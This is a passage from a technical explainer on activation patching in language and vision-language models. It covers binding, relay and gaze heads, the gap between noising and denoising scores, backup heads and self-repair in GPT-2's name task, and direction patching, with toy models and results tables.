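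### Five answers that identify what a patch carried

Each image is a strip of four panels, each showing the outline of a shape with a capital letter inside. The question is "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers start the model's reply with "Answer:", so the colon is the last token of the prompt and the letter comes next. Without any patch, the model answers correctly 98.9% of the time.

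*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that models of this kind handle objects in two steps. Some heads compute the position of the target object, and others use that position to retrieve its features. In the letter task, the first step produces a pointer that identifies a panel but doesn't contain the panel's letter.

To tell a pointer from other information, the researchers paired runs that differ in both the image and the question. The two images show the same four shapes in different orders, with eight different letters. Here is an invented pair that follows their rules.

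| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Star, A | Heart, B | Circle, C | Square, D | The star |
| Source | Circle, E | Square, F | Heart, G | Star, H | The heart |

Without a patch, the model answers A in the target run and G in the source run. After a patch from source to target, each possible answer has a different explanation.

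| Answer after the patch | What the patch carried |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing that changed the answer |
| G | The source's answer |
| C | The source's pointer, "panel 3", which the model then followed in the target image |
| B | The source's request, "heart", which the model then looked up in the target image |
| D | The source's layout, in which the star is in panel 4 |

C, B and D are wrong answers to both prompts, so a patch that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce the predicted letter consistently. A case counts only if the predicted letter is the model's most likely next token. The percentages below are therefore shares of cases, not recovery, and a patch that raises the predicted letter's logit without making it the most likely token scores zero.

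With so many heads to choose from, some would look important by luck. After ranking single heads, the researchers therefore used 100 new pairs to look for the smallest number of top heads that, when patched together, produced the predicted letter in at least 80% of cases. The final results come from 500 further pairs. As a control, they repeated each patch with the same number of random heads from the same layers.

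### The residual stream

The effect of patching the residual stream at the colon depends on the layer. Up to layer 20, the target run keeps its own answer in at least 99.6% of cases. From layer 23 to layer 29, the patch mainly carries the pointer, with a peak of 78.6% at layer 24. From layer 30 onward, it copies the source's answer in at least 95% of cases.

The request and the layout account for at most 6.2% of answers at the colon, which suggests that the model combines them at an earlier token. The researchers therefore patched the stream at every text token after the image, one token and one layer at a time. Only patches at the colon and at the word that names the shape had an effect. Patches at the shape word carried the request up to layer 15 and the pointer around layer 20, but the pointer changed the answer in only 36.1% of cases.

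### Component outputs at the shape word

Patching head outputs at the same word worked far better. Sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21, patched together, carried the pointer in 85.9% of cases. Random heads did so in at most 0.1%, so a general disturbance of those layers can't explain the result, but other sets of heads might work as well. The paper calls the sixteen "binding heads" because they link the shape in the question to a place in the image.

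No single MLP at the shape word carried the pointer. The first MLP carried the request in 98.3% of cases, and no other MLP did so in more than 6.1%. When the first MLP was patched, the embedding of the target's own word ("star" in the example) remained in the stream, yet the model answered about the heart. Later layers must therefore rely mostly on the first MLP's output to identify the shape.

### Queries, keys and values at the shape word

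The output patch shows that the binding heads write a pointer, but not how they compute it. Patching the queries of eight heads made the target run answer the source's question about the target image (B in the example) in 81.0% of cases, so the queries carry the request. A separate search found the eight heads whose keys matter most. When these heads used the source image's keys, the model used the star's position in the source image (D) in 83.1% of cases, so the keys carry the layout.

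Patching both the queries and the keys in all ten heads of the two sets carried the pointer (C) in 95.0% of cases. With both patched, the heads match the source's request against the source's layout, which leads them to the source's panel. Eight of the ten are also binding heads.

The query patch didn't isolate the request completely. In another 8.1% of cases, the answer came from the source's panel, as if the queries had carried the pointer. The pointer forms at this word while the heads run, so later heads compute their queries from a stream that already contains part of it. The researchers then ranked heads by how much their queries moved the request minus how much they moved the pointer. The patch based on this ranking required 128 heads, but it carried the request in 94.5% of cases and the pointer in none.

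Replacing only the image values that the sixteen binding heads read left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases. The shapes occupy the same four places in both images, so if the values encode only place, those from the source and target are interchangeable. The researchers conclude that the binding heads write the answer's location, not what is there. But the values aren't perfectly interchangeable, since adding them to the query and key patch lowered its success rate from 95.0% to 82.6%.

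### Following the pointer to the colon

The colon comes eight tokens after the shape word, so some heads must carry the pointer there. The researchers searched the heads at the colon again, this time replacing the values each head reads from the shape word and the tokens after it. Sixteen "relay heads", mostly in layers 19 to 23, carried the pointer in 87.5% of cases.

This patch used values from the source run, so it didn't show that the relay heads pass on what the binding heads write. To test that, the researchers ran the target with only the binding heads' outputs patched and stored the relay heads' resulting values. They then patched those values into an otherwise unedited target run. This is path patching without freezing, with the binding heads as senders and the relay heads' values as receivers. The pointer transferred in 89.0% of cases. In the reverse test, they kept the binding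 patch but restored the relay heads' original target values, and the model gave the target's own answer in 99.8% of cases.

A third group of heads uses the pointer to retrieve the letter. Patching the queries of 32 "gaze heads" in layers 19 to 34 at the colon transferred the pointer in 74.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads. Patching these heads' image values from the source instead, with their queries unchanged, made the model give the letter in the target's panel of the source image (E in the example) in 93.7% of cases.

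| Heads | Queries patched | Keys patched | Values patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads, at the shape word | Request, 81.0% | Layout, 83.1% | No change, 95.4% |
| Relay heads, at the colon | No change, 86.9% | No change, 99.2% | Pointer, 87.5% |
| Gaze heads, at the colon | Pointer, 74.0% | No change, 93.2% | Source's letter, 93.7% |

Like the position signal in the name task, the pointer is part of a value at one group of heads and part of a query at the next. Patching only queries would probably miss the relay heads, and patching only values would miss the binding heads.

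### Holding the gaze heads' queries

The gaze heads' queries can redirect the answer, but this alone doesn't show that the binding heads' pointer acts through them. To test whether it does, the researchers patched the binding heads' outputs at the shape word, which normally moves the answer to the source's panel. They left this patch in place and, at the colon, overwrote the gaze heads' queries with those from the unpatched target run. This removed the patch's effect on those queries, while other components could still respond to it.

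When the researchers held the gaze heads' queries fixed, the target's own answer returned in 98.4% of cases. When they held the queries of 32 random heads fixed instead, the patched pointer still determined the answer in 86.5% of cases. The binding heads therefore affect the answer almost entirely through the gaze heads' queries.

However, the held queries still affected the output, as the frozen MLPs did in Meng and colleagues' test. The queries contained the target's pointer, so the gaze heads kept retrieving the target's letter. Some of the patched pointer's effect may have reached the output by another route but been too weak to overcome that letter.

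### One residual vector against sixteen heads

Patching the binding heads' outputs carried the pointer in 85.9% of cases. Patching the residual stream at the shape word did so in 36.1%, even though the residual stream there contains everything those heads have written at that word.

This is partly because a residual patch replaces the stream only once, at the start of one layer. A patch at layer 20 includes the outputs of 11 of the 16 binding heads. The other five, in layers 20 and 21, run with the source's request but the target's image, so they may point to the wrong panel. A patch at layer 22 includes all 16 outputs, but by then some relay heads have already read the unpatched stream. Patching the head outputs avoids both problems because it replaces each output in the layer where the head writes it.

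Timing at the relay heads can't be the whole explanation, because 12 of the 16 are in layer 22 or later. The pointer is also spread over several tokens. The tokens between the shape word and the colon read it from the shape word, and the colon can read it from them. Blocking the colon's attention to the shape word preserved 99.7% of answers, and blocking only the in-between tokens' attention to it preserved 90.6%. Blocking both preserved 25.3%, about the rate expected from guessing among four panels.

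A late residual patch at the shape word therefore leaves the old pointer in the other tokens. Patching in the relay heads' values from the source at the shape word alone carried the pointer in 47.3% of cases, and doing so at the question mark alone carried it in 9.9%. No other single token exceeded 0.2%, but all of them together gave 87.5%.

### Blocking the gaze heads

If the pointer acts through the gaze heads' queries, the model should fail to answer correctly when these heads can't attend to the image. The researchers blocked this attention by lowering the heads' attention scores for image tokens so far that the softmax gave those tokens no weight. The model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases.

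Earlier tokens provide a backup when the gaze heads are blocked. The tokens between the shape word and the colon also read the letter from the image, and the colon can copy it from them. Blocking only these tokens from the image left 96.4% of answers intact, while blocking them and the gaze heads together left 2.6%. The researchers also checked whether other heads at the colon took over. They kept the 32 gaze heads blocked and repeated the query search over all 1,152 heads, but the sets they found moved the answer in at most 5.6% of cases.

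The target run keeps its own answer in the holding test because the gaze heads prevent a patched pointer from changing it, and in the blocking test because the model finds the letter without those heads. Both results are possible because the two routes normally supply the same letter. When the routes disagree, the answer usually follows the gaze heads, since patching their queries or values changes it even though the tokens in between still hold the target's letter.

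Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar difference between patching and blocking results in the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. While the model named an object in a photograph, they replaced the residual stream at the text tokens before the last one, in every layer, with values from a run on another image. The answer still matched the original image in 96.7% of cases, which suggests that the last token normally reads the object directly from the image tokens. Yet blocking the last token's attention to the image did not reduce accuracy, because the text tokens contained enough information for the model to answer without that route. Salazar and colleagues conclude that blocking tests whether a model needs a route, while patching tests whether it normally uses it.

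### Heads chosen by attention and heads chosen by patching

The name "gaze heads" comes from *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026), an earlier study of the same model. Gandikota and Bau selected 100 heads by attention alone, choosing those that attended most to whichever panel of a comic strip the question was about. Forcing these heads to attend to a chosen panel made the model describe that panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

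*How VLMs Plan What's Next* compares those 100 heads with the 32 found by patching on the letter task, and 23 of the 32 are among the 100. The comparison also includes heads chosen by attention on the letter task itself.

| Heads patched | Queries: pointer carried | Image values: source's letter given |
|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen by patching | 74.0% | 93.7% |
| 100 chosen by attention on comics | 64.2% | 50.0% |
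| 32 chosen by attention on the letter task | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| 100 chosen by attention on the letter task | 65.3% | 93.4% |

The query column is biased toward the first set because the researchers chose those heads by patching queries. The value column is a fairer test because they didn't use value patches to choose the heads. In that column, a set chosen by attention on the letter task is as effective as the first only when it has three times as many heads.

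A head's attention is an imperfect guide partly because it doesn't determine what the head writes. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, used prompts with several images. They ranked heads by how well each attended to the relevant image, and again by how well a small trained model could identify that image from the head's output. In four models, the two top-100 lists shared only 35 to 47 heads.

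### Keeping track of a list

The researchers also used strips of six panels and asked the model for, say, the letter inside every heart. After each letter and comma, the model must choose the next matching panel. To find out how it keeps its place, they copied the residual stream at the last comma of a source run into the colon of a target run, where the model had not yet written any letters.

The source run had written letters from panels 2 and 4, while the target image had the requested shape in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the patched vector held a count of two, the target run should skip two matches and answer from panel 3. If it held the set of finished panels, the answer should come from panel 1, and if it held the last position, from panel 6. The answer matched the count prediction in 77.8% to 90.8% of cases at layers 13 to 18, and the last-position prediction in 98.4% at layer 20. At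 the layers that held the position, the answer matched the set prediction in at most 1.2% of cases.

Patching heads helped explain where this position comes from. At the last written letter, the researchers gave the binding heads the keys from an image in which that letter was one panel further right. The model then skipped that panel in 84.2% of cases. So the heads that find the requested shape also match each written letter to its panel.

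The researchers found no comparably small set of heads that chooses the next panel. The best set in their main search contained 64 heads, and patching their outputs at the comma changed the choice in only 61.9% of cases. But after the researchers moved the recorded position with a patch at the last letter, holding the comma's whole residual vector at its original value at layer 23 or later restored the original answer in 99.4% of cases. They conclude that many heads in layers 20 to 25 make the choice together.

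### Beyond one synthetic task

These results depend on simple images in which each kind of information leads to a different letter. Ordinary photographs rarely allow this, so the researchers relied mainly on blocking attention and checking where heads attend when they studied natural questions about photographs. The heads did transfer to photographs with the same shapes and letters drawn on top, where the binding heads' outputs carried the pointer in 96.7% of cases.

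Changing a prompt's wording can move the relevant site. When two more sentences followed the shape word, patching the binding heads at that word carried the pointer in only 52.0% of cases. Also patching them at the later tokens of the question raised this to 87.0%, so the same heads were still responsible but acted at more tokens. Salazar and colleagues found a larger change in Qwen3-VL-4B, where listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object recognition from the direct route towards one through the text tokens.

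The effect of a patch also depends on the type of answer. Patching the outputs of the 32 gaze heads made the model name the source's shape in 82.0% of cases when the panels contained plain coloured shapes, but the source's object in only 9.8% when they contained drawn objects.

Other models also use the sites differently. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, blocking its 16 relay heads from the text left every answer intact, while in the 8-billion version only 7.8% of answers stayed intact. In Gemma 3 12B, a residual patch at the colon carried the pointer in at most 30.5% of cases, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Blocking later tokens from the shape word still destroyed 73% of Gemma's answers. The model therefore depends on information from that word, even though patching one residual vector barely reveals the pointer.

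## Why can a decisive residual stream contain no decisive component?

In the shape task, sixteen head outputs carried a pointer that a single residual vector mostly did not. Conversely, patching the residual stream can destroy or restore a whole behaviour even though no single head or MLP has a large effect. This can happen because one component compensates for another, or because the effect consists of many small contributions.

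### One head and its backup

A toy model is enough to produce the mismatch. Head A writes a number $a$ into the residual stream, and the rest of the stream carries a number $e$. A later backup head reads both numbers and writes $0.7\,e\,(1-a)$. The output is the sum of what A and the backup write:

$$Y = a + 0.7\,e\,(1-a)$$

In the clean run, $a = e = 1$, so the backup writes nothing and the output is 1. In the corrupted run, $a$, $e$ and the output are all 0.

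| Patch | A's direct contribution | Backup's contribution | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Loses 30% |
| Noise the stream after A | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loses 100% |
| Noise only A's direct path to the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loses 100% |
| Noise the backup head | 1 | 0 | 1 | Loses 0% |
| Noise A and the backup head | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loses 100% |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Recovers 100% |
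| Denoise everything in the stream except A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Recovers 70% |

All seven results are correct. Noising A leaves $e$ intact, so the backup head replaces 70% of the lost signal. Noising the stream after A also removes $e$, so the backup head cannot replace the lost signal. Noising only the direct path removes A's direct contribution to the output, but the backup head still reads $a = 1$, so it writes nothing. That patch measures A's direct effect, whereas noising A measures its total effect.

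Noising one component at a time never causes a loss above 30%, although noising the whole stream at the same position loses everything. The backup head is even harder to find because it writes 0 in both unpatched runs. Patching it alone therefore has no effect in either direction, and only a joint patch with A reveals it. If the backup's coefficient were 1 instead of 0.7, noising A alone would have no effect either.

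### The interaction between a component and its bypass

Vaidvanathan and colleagues trace the gap between noising and denoising to the bypass. Let $Y(b, m)$ be the output when the bypass takes its value from run $b$ and the patched component takes its value from run $m$, with 1 for the clean run and 0 for the corrupted run. Then

$$\text{denoising} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

$$\text{noising} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) = \text{denoising} + \text{interaction}$$

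$$\text{interaction} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)$$

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising score the pure effect because it comes only from routes through the component, while the bypass stays at its corrupted value. Noising measures the pure effect plus the interaction. For head A, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.7, so the noising score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

However, which score counts as "pure" depends on which prompt is the baseline. If the two prompts swap labels, noising becomes denoising, and the score that contained the interaction becomes the pure one. A's denoising score of 100% is measured in a state where the backup can't act, which isn't the model's normal state when it does the task.

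An interaction is also different from a mediated effect. If the backup wrote $0.7\,(1-a)$ regardless of $e$, it would still offset 70% of any change in A. But noising and denoising would both change the output by 0.3, and the interaction would be zero.

Denoising A and noising everything except A produce the same run, with A clean and the rest corrupted. A's denoising score and the noising score of its bypass must therefore sum to 100%, and so must A's noising score and the denoising score of its bypass. In the toy model, these sums are 100% + 0% and 30% + 70%.

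How large can the interaction be? Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the component and in the bypass between the two runs, and let $\Psi$ be the function by which later layers turn the residual stream into the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

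where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. In the toy model, both changes are 1 and the mixed second derivative is −0.7 everywhere, so the interaction is as large as the bound allows. It disappears if the component or the bypass is the same in both runs, or if the later layers respond to the two changes additively.

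The bound suggests that noising and denoising agree better when the two prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the heads' noising and denoising scores was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt switches only one word between singular and plural. It was 0.60 on a gender-bias task and 0.51 on both the greater-than task and the name task with three unrelated names. The correlation was lower in larger models, at 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

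Artificial benchmarks can hide the problem, so a patching method that looks reliable on them can still mislead on trained models. Tracr, for example, is a compiler that sets a transformer's weights to carry out a given program. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested, the interaction stayed below 0.00001 for every component and input.

### Several components at once

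When an experimenter noises a set $C$ of components together, further terms appear. Write $Y_C$ for the output after noising the set and $Y_{\varnothing}$ for the clean output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' theorem for several components gives

$$Y_{\varnothing} - Y_C = \sum_{M \in C} \text{denoising}(M) + \sum_{M \in C} \text{interaction}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

The cross-interaction xINT is defined for a pair or larger group of components. For two components, it is the effect of noising both together minus the effects of noising each separately. For A and the backup head, this gives 1 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.7. A positive value means that each component matters more when the other is noised, and a negative value means that each matters less.

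Single-component patches can't measure these terms. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them, one for each subset of two or more heads.

### The name task's heads, scored both ways

The table shows some of the heads that Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored on the name task, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. All values are in units of logit difference.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
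|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

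Head 9.9 behaves much like head A. It ranks first of 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Head 9.6, one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, drops from second to 142nd, and its effect changes sign. An experimenter who relied on noising would conclude that this head makes the model worse.

The next four heads in the table help the model find the repeated name, but their effect depends on interaction with later components. Denoising them has almost no effect because the corrupted prompt contains neither "John" nor "Mary". The restored signal can shift the name movers' attention away from the position where "John" first appears in the clean prompt, but in the corrupted prompt this can't favour either name. Noising reveals these heads because it removes their signal from a run in which all later components can use it.

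Even noising finds the induction heads only with a suitable corrupted prompt. Head 5.5 ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, but none of the four induction heads is among the top 26 when the corrupted prompt only swaps the names.

Noising all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 for noising only the circuit's 26 heads. Both prompts end with the same token, so when every head output at that position comes from the corrupted run, each MLP there also computes its corrupted output, and the final residual vector is identical to the corrupted run's. Patching all the heads is therefore equivalent to patching the final residual stream, and 3.68 is the whole gap in logit difference between the two runs. Noising the 26 heads alone lowers the logit difference by 129% of that gap.

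The other 118 heads account for the gap. When the circuit is intact, noising these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help produce the correct answer. When the circuit is already noised, noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they push the output towards "John". The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

The theorem can also break down the circuit's own 4.75. The denoising scores of the 26 heads sum to 3.51 and their interactions to 2.15, which leaves −0.91 for all the cross-interactions. This remainder is small because much larger terms partly cancel. The 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that feeds it contribute −3.49 in total. A negative total is expected for a chain, because removing one link leaves the other with less to pass on. The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover contribute +2.62.

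Those eight positive values don't indicate backup. Noising S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm that head 10.7 does, from 1.25 to 0.62, because 10.7 depends on 8.6's signal. The sign of a cross-interaction alone doesn't identify its mechanism.

### Backup heads in the name task

Wang and colleagues discovered compensation in 2022, when they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages over prompts containing three unrelated names. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching in the damaged model and selected eight heads that now had a strong direct effect on the output, which they called backup name movers.

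Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names, and the other two mainly copied "John". Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing components.

The discovery exposed a weakness in the usual test of a circuit, which checks whether it can do the task alone. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough, one of them alone will pass. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion called completeness. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit, then $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of the circuit's components. Their circuit passed when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search found sets for which the difference reached 3.09, or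 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit was still missing something the model could use when $K$ was removed.

Later measurements revise the account of what compensates for removing the name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared each head's noising effect before and after the removal. For three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, the effect changed by less than 0.02, so these heads contribute about as much with the name movers present as without them. Head 10.2 did behave like a backup, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2's effect went from −0.36 to 0.24.

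The largest change was in negative name mover 10.7, which is outside the backup group. It went from −1.25 to 0.27, a change of 1.52, while the changes in all eight backup heads sum to 1.06. More than half of that sum comes from head 11.2, which also works against the right answer in the intact model. Much of the apparent backup therefore comes from heads that stop working against the right answer once the name movers are removed.

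*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backup heads by scoring each of the 141 other heads on how much its effect grows once the three name movers are knocked out. Ranked by this score, a documented backup head had a 0.94 chance of placing above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 0.60 when heads were ablated one at a time in the intact model and 0.5 for a random ranking. The comparison is biased towards the growth score, because Wang and colleagues had selected the eight documented backup heads by their effect after the same knockout. A head can also rank high with only a small change if most other heads barely change.

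### Self-repair beyond one circuit

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers. When they removed an attention layer from a model that was recalling facts, another attention layer's effect increased. They asked whether the original layer was responsible for the output, or the parts that take over when it is gone. In the toy model, A writes the entire clean output, and its 30% noising score measures how hard it is to replace. Whether A is responsible for the output depends on whether "responsible" means writing the output or being hard to replace.

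Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation in ordinary text. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where both changes refer to the correct next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. For head A in the toy model, the output falls by 0.3 and the direct effect by 1, so self-repair is 0.7.

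Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair on average, but the repair was usually incomplete. It also varied so much from token to token that it sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Part of it, possibly 30%, involves no backup component at all. Removing a head usually shrinks the final residual vector, and because the final normalisation divides by that vector's size, everything that remains becomes larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the patch, and no other component responds, then

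$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 of a token's logit of 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. The logit difference is much less sensitive to the scale, which multiplies only the difference between two logits. For a difference of 3.56, the same 2% adds just 0.07.

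Rushing and Nanda also traced some self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons. These neurons normally cancel part of a head's contribution, and they cancel less when that contribution is removed. Which neurons do this varies from prompt to prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, compensating components already oppose a signal in the clean run, rather than switching on after an ablation, and the ablation removes that signal. To test this, Ahmad and colleagues weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it.

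They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons step by step towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much later neurons and other fixed directions contributed to the verdict at each step. For a direction $r$, they propose the law

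$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the clean run, 0 halfway between the two statements and −1 after a full swap. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ marks what they call a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core signal weakens.

The directions' contributions changed almost linearly with $\lambda$. If the directions switched on only after the signal failed, their contributions would have stayed flat and then risen. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at values in between with a median error of 9% of the response range. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This fits the large change in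 head 10.7. The toy backup also responds linearly, since it writes 0.35 when A is at half strength.

The law could also explain why self-repair looked noisy. Setting a component to zero or to its average moves the signal by a different amount on each prompt, so even a perfectly linear response would appear erratic. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only one true-or-false task and one circuit, and they chose directions that write words about truth or falsity. The explanation remains untested on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found the noise. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation in the true-or-false task, a low share that is unsurprising because the task's score is a difference between logits.

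### Many small contributions

This mismatch can also occur without compensation. Suppose ten heads each add 0.6 to one token's attention score, and 100 other tokens each have a score of 0. The token receives 80% of the attention with all ten contributions and 1% with none. Denoising one head recovers about 1% of this gap, and noising one head loses about 14% of it. The contributions add up in the score, but the softmax makes their effects on attention far from additive.

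In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) found keys that depend on many heads in this way. Kim trained language models with two towers of layers. One tower stores context, and the other attends to that context to predict the next token. Heads in the storage tower record the previous token at each position, and heads in the prediction tower match against that record to continue a repeated passage.

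Kim disrupted the match by swapping two tokens in the first copy of a passage, then restored clean values in the storage tower. In one model, restoring the strongest previous-token head recovered 10% of the lost logit difference. Restoring the three main previous-token heads at the positions that supply the keys recovered 25%, and restoring all heads at those positions recovered 77%. In a second model that differed only in its random seed, restoring the strongest head alone recovered 37%. So whether a task has a decisive component can depend on the random seed used in training.

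Sathyanarayanan and Xu found a similar spread in their models with activations rounded to four bits. They restored heads to full precision on induction and on retrieval, which requires the model to recall the value paired with a key. The table shows how many of each task's top 12 heads helped when restored alone.

| Model | Retrieval: heads that help alone | Retrieval: recovery from the top 30 together | Induction: heads that help alone |
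|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 of 12 | 0.71 | 7 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 of 12 | 0.74 | 10 of 12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 of 12 | 0.59 | 11 of 12 |

The retrieval result doesn't by itself prove that the heads interact. If 30 heads contributed equally and independently to the recovery of 0.71 in Qwen3-4B, each would add about 0.024. The 95% interval for the joint result runs from 0.57 to 0.84, and an experiment with that much uncertainty could easily miss such small contributions. Recovery also grew fairly steadily, from 0.30 with 10 heads to 0.71 with 30, as it would if the effects added up.

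Other results in the same study are harder to explain by addition. Sathyanarayanan and Xu normally rotated the activations before rounding to spread out extreme values. When they skipped the rotation and rounded to six bits in Qwen3-1.7B, restoring the top 30 heads recovered 1.78 of the gap. Restoring everything would recover exactly 1, so the remaining damaged components must be lowering the score less, or even raising it, once those heads are clean. The circuit of 26 heads is a similar case, since intervening on it lowers the score more than intervening on all 144 heads.

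### Windows of adjacent layers

Researchers sometimes deal with weak single-layer effects by patching several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did with ten MLPs. Zhang and Nanda tested whether such a window has a larger effect than its layers do separately. In GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP outputs at the last token of a fact's subject, first one layer at a time and then in windows. With the same kind of corruption and measure as Meng and colleagues, the peak effect of the windows was larger than the peak sum of the single-layer effects:

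| Layers in the window | Peak joint effect divided by peak sum |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

With other measures and corruptions, the joint effect was still typically at least 20% larger. Zhang and Nanda offer two possible reasons. When only one MLP is patched, the next one still computes from a partly corrupted stream and adds a corrupted output, which patching a window of layers would replace. The layers may also produce a large boost together that none can produce alone.

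The peak also depends on the corruption method. Zhang and Nanda found that it was two to five times as high when they corrupted the subject with random noise as when they replaced it with another real subject. They advise trying single layers first and treating a window's result as a joint effect of all its layers.

Cross-interactions between pairs of layers can help separate such explanations. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed MLPs by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts whose start year ended in "01". Removing the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops and suggests that the two MLPs partly do the same job. The MLP in layer 0 had negative cross-interactions with those in layers 1, 2 and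 3, which fits later MLPs depending on it. A window over these layers would combine both kinds of relationship in one number.

### Which disagreements are errors

The two scores for head 9.9 measure different things. Its denoising score of 2.575 shows that the head can supply most of the missing signal when every other component is corrupted, while its noising score of 0.294 shows that the model loses little without it when every other component is clean. Likewise, a residual patch tests everything the stream carries at that point, while a component patch tests one term of it.

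Noising and denoising test different things, so it is wrong to conclude from noising that the model barely uses head 9.9, or from denoising that head 8.6 plays no part. It is also wrong to assume that a shortfall in the sum of single-head scores means some heads are missing from the list.

Other disagreements indicate a fault in the experiment, because the architecture rules them out. If both prompts end with the same token, patching all heads at all positions must give the same result as patching the final residual vector. A component's denoising score and the noising score of its bypass must sum to 100%. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also check in their code that patching every route out of a head together gives the same result as restoring the head outright. These checks apply to patches that replace whole values, but patching a single direction can have an effect that patching the whole vector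 does not.

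## Can a smaller patch have an effect that a larger one lacks?

In GPT-2 small's name task, patching all the hidden activations of one MLP slightly helps the model, while patching a single direction within those activations removes almost half of the logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports this result and argues that the single-direction patch works by putting the MLP in a state it doesn't normally reach.

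A direction is a unit vector $d$ in the space of a site's values. Patching it copies how far the source value extends along $d$ and keeps the rest of the target value:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + \big(d\cdot h_{\text{source}} - d\cdot h_{\text{target}}\big)\,d$$

Researchers patch directions because one component often holds several kinds of information, and many findings suggest that models store each kind along its own direction. The patch can change the output only if the two runs differ along $d$ and later layers respond to changes along $d$. The runs can differ along one part of $d$ while later layers respond to changes along a different part.

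### A construction in two dimensions

Suppose a component holds two numbers. The first varies with the input, but later layers use only the second, which is 0 on every input. The component's value is (1, 0) in the target run and (−1, 0) in the source run.

| Patched | Value after the patch | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (1, 0) | 0 |
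| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | 0 |
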